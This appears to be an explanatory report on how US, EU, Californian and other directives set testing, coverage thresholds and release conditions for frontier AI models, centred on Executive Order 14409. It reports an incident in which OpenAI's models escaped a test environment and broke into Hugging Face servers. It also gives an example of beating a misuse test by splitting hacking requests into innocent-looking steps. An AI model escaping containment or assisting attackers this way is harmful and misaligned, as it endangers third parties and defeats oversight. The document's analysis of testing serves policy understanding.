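# How Government Directives Set and Check the Conditions for Releasing AI Systems

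## What a release directive has to settle

A release directive is an official instruction in which a government sets, or tries to set, the conditions under which an AI system may go out to users. Usually the condition is a test of some kind. The instruction may be an order from a president to government agencies, a regulation that companies must obey or a technical standard, and it may require action or only ask for it. ("Directive" has its everyday sense here, wider than in European Union law, where it names one particular type of act.)

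Governments mostly have frontier models in mind. These are general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, that match or exceed the best existing ones. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 sorts their dangers into misuse by people (cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunction (including loss of control over the system) and effects on society, such as mass job losses. That summary comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration's policy. Testing a single model before release is mainly relevant to misuse and malfunction. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and the resulting fear of misuse led to the latest US order.

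### Kinds of instrument and whom they bind

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it can bind anyone in the legislature's jurisdiction, including companies. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed statutes on frontier models. By June 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress had got as far as a discussion draft.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines it. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. A House committee wrote in 1957 that orders govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders*, 2014). So a president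 can tell the Secretary of Commerce to have a test ready by August, but can't oblige a company to take it unless the Constitution or a statute provides that power.

Richards describes two cases that show why it matters whether a statute supports a president's order. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. In April 2020 President Trump ordered his Secretary of Agriculture to see that meat and poultry plants kept operating. He could cite the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give priority to contracts and allocate materials for national defence. Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case still guides the courts. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress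 has authorised the act and weakest when Congress has ruled it out, with a "zone of twilight" in between. An order that imposed AI licences without a statute would fall, at best, in that middle zone.

The Congressional Research Service finds the distinction between a presidential memorandum and an executive order "more a matter of form than of substance." The main technical difference is which documents the government must publish. Three days after signing the June 2026 order, President Trump used a memorandum to tell the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

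An instruction to officials becomes a duty for companies through regulations. In the United States, agencies write these using powers given to them by statute. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and gave the Secretary powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to do so. The order also placed testing and reporting duties on AI developers. For those, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, as the Mercatus Center, a research centre, notes.

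Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 cites no particular statute as the source of its authority, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework and rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary in Just Security, argues that this disclaimer conceded nothing, because the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute and courts would have stopped it at once. The Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary "in name only", because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of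 public access. Both points can be right, since export controls rest on their own statutes and regulations, and any compulsion developers felt came from those controls rather than from the order.

In the European Union, a "regulation" is closer to a statute. Under the EU's founding treaties, it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012). The EU's AI Act is a regulation. An EU directive binds the member states to a result and leaves them to write the national law that achieves it, as EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains.

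A technical standard is a document that sets out what a product or process must do, often including how to test it. Its force depends on the law behind it. China, which has put its tests for generative AI into a national standard, distinguishes mandatory standards, which organisations must implement, from recommended ones, which the state only encourages them to adopt (LexisNexis' translation, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017). Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law*. A recommended standard can still have force if a regulator or a large customer makes compliance a condition of something else.

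Instruments also differ in how long they last and who can enforce them. A later president can revoke an executive order by signing another, and Trump revoked Biden's after less than fifteen months. The 2026 order contains the usual clause that gives no one a legal right to enforce it against the government, so a company or citizen who thinks an agency has neglected its task cannot sue under the order.

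### The seven things

Knowing whom an instrument binds does not yet tell a developer whether a particular model may go out. For that, someone has to have settled seven things:

1. Who acts: which office writes the test, who runs it and who receives the result.
2. By when: a date for the office to finish its preparations, and a length of time for each review.
3. Which systems are covered.
4. Which test the testers run, on what version of the system and with what tools.
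5. What counts as passing.
6. Who checks that the testers did what the directive required, and that the test was worth running.
7. What happens after a pass, after a failure and after no answer at all.

A directive needs a separate rule for when there is no answer on whether a system is fit for release, because the developer may decline the test, the agency may miss its deadline, or the result may be inconclusive. Allowing release by default takes the decision away from a slow agency, while forbidding it by default lets a slow agency hold a product back indefinitely without giving a reason.

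Directives tend to give more detail on the items at the top of this list than on those at the bottom, as Executive Order 14409 does. It names the offices and dates but leaves a classified process to determine which models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might look into. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model but sets no condition for the model to meet in that time. According to Just Security's commentary, it is unclear what is supposed to happen when the 30 days are up. Given the disclaimer about licensing, the developer is presumably free to release the model if the government does not respond.

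### Two thresholds and a criterion

In discussions of AI testing, "threshold" refers to several different lines. One is the coverage threshold, which determines whether a directive applies to a system at all. Suppose a ministry fears that AI models will help amateurs break into hospital computers, and issues a directive that applies to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). If a company has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations, the directive applies to it.

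Testers now have Heron attack a mock hospital network of twenty computers. The directive requires stronger safeguards for any model that can take over all twenty without human help. That level of dangerous ability is called a capability threshold. Heron reaches it, so the company adds filters meant to block requests for help with hacking.

Under the release criterion, the company may sell access to Heron only if Heron does not help people attack hospitals when its filters are on. Nobody could score this criterion as written, so the ministry adds a pass mark that allows Heron to comply with at most two out of 200 requests for such help. Heron complies with one, so it passes.

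The coverage threshold measures how much computing the company used to train the model, the capability threshold measures what the model can do, and the release criterion measures what it will do for a member of the public once the safeguards are on. A model's result on one is therefore weak evidence about its result on the others. A rival's model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations might take over the mock network just as easily, but nobody would find out, because it falls below the coverage threshold and is never tested.

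Actual directives don't keep these lines separate. One part of Biden's order used a measure of size, 10^26 operations (along with a condition about the computers used), as a proxy for the ability to assist malicious hacking until the Secretary of Commerce could work out proper technical criteria. Trump's order instead directs the National Security Agency to draw the line for a "covered frontier model" by cyber capability itself. But the order has no release criterion, so a model that crosses the line goes to a review with no particular standard to pass.

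### Verification and validation

Heron passed its test, but two questions remain about that result, which engineers call verification and validation. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased the verification question as "am I building the product right?" and the validation question as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his version, and NASA's systems engineering handbook has nearly the same pair. The handbook adds that verification tests compare a product with its written requirements, usually in a controlled setting with trained staff, while validation tests check whether it does the job in realistic conditions, with the sort of people who will use it.

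Engineers apply the terms "verification" and "validation" to requirements as well as to products. In a conference presentation on the two terms, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) phrase the validation question for requirements as, "Are the requirements the right requirements"? This sense matters most for a release directive because a government writes the requirements and somebody else builds the product. For a directive, verification means checking that a system met a stated requirement, which includes checking that the testers ran the required test as specified. Validation means checking that the requirement or test fits its purpose, which here is to track the harm that the directive is meant to prevent.

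In the Heron example, an inspector goes through the company's records and verifies the result. The testers sent all 200 requests to the version of Heron that the company means to sell, with the same filters, and correctly counted one lapse.

However, each of the 200 requests asked openly, in a single message, for help with breaking into a hospital. A sensible attacker would ask for a program that lists the machines on a network, then for an explanation of an error message, then for a tidier version of some code, and would never mention a hospital. Suppose a researcher rewrites the 200 requests as series of innocent-looking questions, and Heron helps with 120 of them. The inspector's report was still accurate and the result was verified, but the test was invalid because it measured whether Heron refuses people who state their aim, and the ministry wanted to know whether Heron would help with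 attacks.

Even if the ministry had specified the cunning questions from the start, making the test far closer to valid, a company that ran it on an older, more cautious version of Heron would still have produced a worthless pass. More inspectors would catch the wrong version, but the ministry would have to rewrite the test to fix the blunt questions.

### What "release" can mean

A directive about release also has to specify which stage of release it covers, since a model usually reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first. Selected partners, such as security firms or hospital operators, may come next. The developer may then open the model to the public through its own servers, where customers send requests and get answers while the model stays on those servers. Or the developer may publish the weights, the long list of numbers produced by training that makes up the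 model, for anyone to download and run.

These stages differ most in what the developer can still do afterwards. If people use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once others have downloaded the weights. Biden's order named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a risk of wide availability, while also acknowledging substantial benefits to innovation. Heron's pass therefore applies, at most, to Heron behind the company's filters. It would provide almost no evidence about a downloadable Heron whose users could switch the filters off.

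A review period's protection depends on which event ends it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days end when the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get early access. Just Security's commentary faults press reports for describing this as a review before public release, because the order sets no terms for releasing the model to the general public. Review terms can also cover internal use. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, the unpublished framework that followed would give employees limited access to a model during the review and would not cover models with public weights.

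Developers already work in these stages, so whether a company has released a model may have no single answer. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, and the go-ahead for a broad launch became public on 8 July. One model can also exist in two versions with different audiences. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, Claude Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

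### From 2023 to late 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later Trump signed an order on removing barriers to AI, and in December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June 2026, and export controls on Anthropic's models followed on 12 June. The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. A White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration chose not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry were still guessing which models it covered, what the thresholds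 were and who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers.

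## Assigning agency tasks and deadlines

Most of Executive Order 14409 assigns tasks to government offices. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 and the time limits run from that day, so the 30-day tasks fell due on 2 July and the 60-day tasks on 1 August. The table is based on the order's text in the Federal Register. "Secretary of War" is the administration's secondary title for the Secretary of Defense, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks.

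| Clause | Task | Responsible body | Due | Stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | None beyond "appropriate and expeditious action" |
| 2(b) | Prioritise the cyber defence of the War Department's systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | None beyond "appropriate and expeditious action" |
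| 2(c) | Speed up the defence of civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states and infrastructure operators to get such tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | Binding Operational Directives and other guidance |
| 2(d) | Coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | Secretary of the Treasury | 2 July | An AI cybersecurity clearinghouse |
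| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | A finding on whether any programme has suitable funds |
| 2(f) | Hire more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Expanded "hiring and placement pathways" |
| 3(a) | Assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | 1 August | A classified benchmarking process and a threshold |
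| 3(b) | Let developers give the government early access to models | The same three departments | 1 August | A voluntary framework |
| 4 | Prioritise the prosecution of AI-assisted computer crime | Attorney General | No date | None |

Only clauses 3(a) and 3(b) deal with the release of AI models. The rest of the table is about defending networks and prosecuting people who break into them.

An office can hardly fail to comply with clauses 2(a) and 2(b). Both require it to "prioritize" something within 30 days, and if it says it has done so, nobody outside could show otherwise. An office could comply fully with clause 2(e) by finding that no grant money exists. Clause 2(d) is easier to check because it gave Treasury a concrete task, forming a clearinghouse, with a deadline of 2 July.

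The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, twelve days after the due date. The announcement date comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed in a lawsuit to get the government's AI rules released. According to a press release quoted in the complaint, the clearinghouse had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, so Treasury may have formed it on time and announced it late. The White House did not name any participating companies or give the terms of participation.

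GOLD EAGLE also depends on liability protections and funding that only Congress can provide. Companies that share information about cyber threats rely on protections in a 2015 statute, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official conceded at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service noted in July that Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

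The deadlines are slightly out of order. Clause 2(c) gave CISA until 2 July to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. But no one had to decide what counted as a covered frontier model until 1 August.

It is also hard to say who would be at fault if the section 3 tasks were late. The order assigns both the benchmarking process and the framework to Treasury, War and Homeland Security together, and has them consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks makes it look as though each task has a lead agency, because it puts the NSA first for the benchmarking process and Treasury first for the framework. The Research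 Service also finds the resources and division of roles for the benchmarking work unclear.

### What the NSA Director determines

Clause 3(a) directs the three departments to "develop and maintain" a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to "determine the threshold" for designating a model as a covered frontier model. It assigns "such a determination" to the Director of NSA.

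The clause does not make clear which determination it means. The nearest thing the word could refer to is the threshold. On that reading, the Director sets the threshold, perhaps revising it as models improve, and someone else finds out which models exceed it. But the same sentence also mentions designating a model, so the Director's job could instead be to decide, model by model, what is covered. I think most lawyers would say the grammar favours the threshold, though either reading fits the clause's purpose.

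The difference affects how a developer can dispute its model's status. If the Director only sets the threshold, the dispute is about a measurement, which another office might correct, but if the Director designates each model, the developer is arguing with the person who made the decision. Under clause 3(b), developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered, but the clause names no office, so it doesn't settle which role the Director has.

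In either case the Director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other War Department representatives. The list omits Treasury, which comes first among the departments in charge of section 3, and NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body. The NSA therefore has a large part in both setting the standard and judging models against it. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how its own model scored.

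### Thirty days before what?

The framework in clause 3(b) would let developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that get it early. The government's access would last "up to 30 days" and come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners".

The government's window counts back from a model's release to partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) makes the common mistake of placing it before public release. Suppose the company from the earlier example plans to give Heron to a few security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The window would open no earlier than 1 September and close on 1 October. The government would have no exclusive access during the following two months, when the security firms might discover something alarming.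 If the company released Heron straight to the public, the clause would have no event to count back from.

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum. The clause sets no minimum, so a company that handed Heron over on 29 September would still comply with its wording.

The clause also doesn't specify what the government should do with the model. The Congressional Research Service interprets the window as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), officials will use the models to find ways to make critical infrastructure more secure. These are different activities, and a team looking for vulnerabilities in a power company's software wants a capable model but has little reason to ask whether the public should have it.

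No clause sets a pass mark for either activity. A high benchmark score makes a model subject to the review, but no score, failure rate or list of safeguards would end the review.

### No licence and no right to sue

The licensing disclaimer in clause 3(c) covers only "this section", and clause 5(a) separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the disclaimer does not rule out all licence requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that it does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

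Clause 5(c) rules out lawsuits under the order, even if officials kept Heron for 50 days or never finished the threshold. The company might still have a claim under a contract or a statute. Protect Democracy used a statute when it sued to see the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records.

### From the May draft to the August framework

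Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. The signed order cut that to 30. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the cyber-defence tasks in section 2 "clearly good" and treats the shorter window as the main change. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could fail if the review is too short to identify the risks.

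The framework was due on Saturday, 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official told Axios that the deadline had been met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said talks were under way with "many more" companies. The official also confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

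On Tuesday 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting. Forlini's sources said the companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. She described the document as the "current draft" and could not establish whether it was final. The claim that a finished text existed on 1 August therefore relies on an official's statement.

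Outsiders know the contents only through people briefed at that meeting. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the last two criteria weren't clearly defined. These criteria fit oddly with the order, which has the NSA use measured cyber capability to decide which models are covered. The classified benchmark may supply the missing definitions, but the accounts don't explain how it relates to the criteria.

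Officials from several offices would take part in a review, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Companies should submit models as close to launch as possible, which makes the government more likely to examine what customers will get but leaves less time to fix a problem. The framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their developers release them. The sources couldn't say who the trusted partners were, or whether a foreign government could be one.

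According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA was taking a key role in the programme by late August. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. By early December, there were no reports that the framework had been published.

### The dispute over secrecy

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it doesn't require the framework to be classified or published. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", but gave no reason for the decision.

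A column in Semafor offers a fuller defence of the secrecy. It concedes that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire little confidence, but argues that the government has no mature method to conceal ("there isn't a ball to hide yet") and that private companies know far more about AI safety than officials do. In the column's view, the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, some of which it may want for its own cyber operations, and any state would keep that private.

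This is a reasonable argument for keeping secret what the government learns from a model, and it may also support classifying the threshold. It is a much weaker argument for hiding the procedure, such as how long officials keep a model, who may use it, and how they choose the trusted partners. If the procedure is as minimal as the column suggests, publishing it would reveal little. An official could answer that an adversary would want to know how minimal it is, but no official has made that argument publicly.

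The critics are not demanding full disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations sent to the president on 9 September, accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Protect Democracy requests the framework's text, the names of its participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

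One complaint is that the framework puts smaller companies at a competitive disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent from the preview, although Forlini's sources said some smaller firms attended the August meeting. A company that hasn't read the rules cannot plan a launch around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some developers of open models also fear customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. But Nolan notes that companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles and could use the time to catch up. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

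Critics also disagree about what should replace the arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, objects to leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Publication would let both critics check the demands on companies, which Thierer fears are excessive and Trahan fears are incomplete.

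The complaint's most practical argument is that outside evaluators may duplicate the government's testing or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and outside evaluators had published their own investigation. Those evaluators can't tell whether the government's review checks for the same kind of failure.

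Protect Democracy sent information requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would speed up the release of the records, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argues that speed matters because developers put out new models every few weeks or months, so a framework disclosed after years of litigation would describe reviews that were long over.

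### Three ways to meet a deadline

An official who reports that a task is complete may mean that a document exists, that an office is now able to do something, or that testers have run tests. A ministry could write a good plan for testing Heron but have no one able to carry it out. It could also hire the staff and build the mock hospital network but never receive a model to test.

Executive Order 14409 required the departments only to "design" the framework, so a document is enough to complete that task. They must "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so that task also requires the capacity to run it. The official's statement to Axios in August covered the framework but not the benchmarking process, which was due the same day. The public therefore does not know whether the NSA had a working benchmark on 1 August.

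The government had already reviewed some models before the 1 August deadline. Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. The deadline is therefore little help in dating when the government began examining models. The government may have been formalizing a practice it had already improvised.

#### Executive Order 14110

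President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, contained many more tasks, and much of what agencies produced under it was public. Its 90-day tasks were due on 28 January 2024. The Commerce Department had to require developers of the largest models to report on how they trained the models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. It also had to propose the rule on foreign customers of cloud-computing companies. Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors.

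On 29 January the White House announced that agencies had completed the 90-day actions. Commerce had invoked the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers and had proposed the cloud rule. Nine agencies had sent risk assessments to Homeland Security. The public could read the proposed rule but not the developers' reports, which let officials see test results that companies had previously kept to themselves.

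NIST was given the main 270-day tasks on testing, due on 26 July 2024. It had to write guidelines for safe development and for red-team testing, and start work on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. By the deadline it had published final guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. NIST's new AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) released its guidance on preventing misuse of the most capable models as a draft for public comment, then published a second draft in January 2025. It is debatable whether a draft meets a deadline to "establish" guidelines, but outsiders could read it and judge for themselves.

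NIST's publications remained available after Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, because the rescission didn't withdraw guidance that had already been published. The reporting duty was more vulnerable because Commerce still had the Defense Production Act but no longer had a president's instruction to use it for this purpose. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed a regulation to make the reports a regular requirement. A final regulation would have been harder to undo, but neither this one nor the cloud rule was final when the order was rescinded.

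#### The October 2024 memorandum

One of the 270-day tasks in Biden's order was to prepare a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their public release, a kind of deadline that neither executive order contained. The tests had to cover whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. The institute also had to give developers feedback on the risks it found.

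A target of two is much easier to check than an order to prioritise. But the task was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the institute only had to "pursue" the tests, so if every company had refused, it could still have reported a good-faith attempt.

Companies cooperated with the institute, which had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. With its British counterpart, the institute published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December, both well before the deadline. But Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so its pre-release tests could not have been a response to the memorandum. The reports therefore supply one new test, or two if the Sonnet evaluation is counted.

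The institutes called their findings preliminary, and the memorandum set no pass mark, so meeting the deadline did not establish that either model was fit for release. The public reports did name the models, describe the tests and give results that outsiders could criticise, which was more than the underlying agreements guaranteed. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

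The memorandum also gave the NSA 120 days, until February 2025, to develop a capacity for rapid, classified testing of AI models' ability to assist cyberattacks. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA and its partners 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking much the same ability. The NSA may have built the earlier capacity and needed to expand it, or it may have built very little. Because the work is classified, the public may not learn which.

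#### Dates for the companies

The newest deadlines apply to companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, the administration met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set some, and published them the same day. In this respect the accord differs from the framework, which is also a voluntary arrangement with large developers.

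By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce technical controls, and it must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the controls include monitoring meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work.

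## Deciding which models are covered

A developer will want to know whether a directive applies to a model before paying to train it. Under Executive Order 14409, that depends on a classified threshold of cyber capability. Most other governments have published a numerical threshold, usually for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### What a government could measure

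In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) judge a coverage threshold by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a developer can predict whether a model will be covered, and how well it keeps up with the technology. No measure does well on all four criteria.

Training compute is easy to predict, because a company knows months ahead roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. A company that stays under a compute threshold to avoid regulation has to give up some training, which tends to make its model perform worse. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) base their case on this link between compute and performance. Larger training runs give models more capabilities, and many of these, such as automated hacking, have harmful uses as well as good ones. But compute is only indirect evidence of what a model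 can do, so Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the threshold and consider other metrics alongside it.

A developer's revenue is even simpler to measure, because accountants already report it. A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork and puts it on companies that can afford lawyers. But revenue has very little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with two billion dollars from investors and no revenue could train a model that is very good at hacking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Newsom, warns that thresholds based on the developer may miss key players. It calls training compute perhaps the most attractive option, according to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive.

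The number of users shows how widely a fault would spread. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This measure comes too late for a review before release, because a new model has no users. A government could only guess how many it would have, for example by assuming that Heron's customers would switch to its successor.

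Measured capability is the criterion closest to what governments worry about. But someone has to test each model after it is built, and a careless tester may place a dangerous model below the threshold for coverage.

Finally, an official can designate models one by one. This covers models that a formula would miss, such as a small model that is unexpectedly good at designing toxins. But developers then have to guess which models the official will designate, unless the law sets criteria and gives them a way to object.

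### The figures in the law

Governments that chose compute have mostly settled on one of two figures, a factor of ten apart.

| Instrument | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the training data is primarily biological sequences | None for the developers' reporting duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line |
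| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | A $100 million compute cost in the bill as first passed; later amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue line |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, a figure set by decree | The model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights |

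When President Biden signed his order in October 2023, outside estimates indicated that every existing model had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the general threshold was meant for future models. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models of proteins and genomes are much smaller than chatbots. The protein model ESM3, released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one. The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a gap, since a chatbot whose training data included some genomes would still have faced only the general threshold.

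In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that the model will cross it. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include data quality, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after designation. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk have extra duties, including testing.

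SB 53 has no such procedure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good results) or other material modification. Large frontier developers are distinguished from the rest by a revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. Legislators also conceded, in findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

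*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

### Working out a model's compute

For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

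Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, with about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

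6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's training run used nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. A model of that size crosses the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through the run, and would need about 41 trillion to reach the American one. Meta could have calculated this before training began.

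The estimate gets rougher for newer models. Many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction belongs in the formula. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula leaves out, because the model has to produce long answers before they can be rewarded. Laws also differ in which computing counts. A recital to the EU Act includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. A developer near a threshold could therefore get different totals for the same model under the two laws.

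### How a fixed line ages

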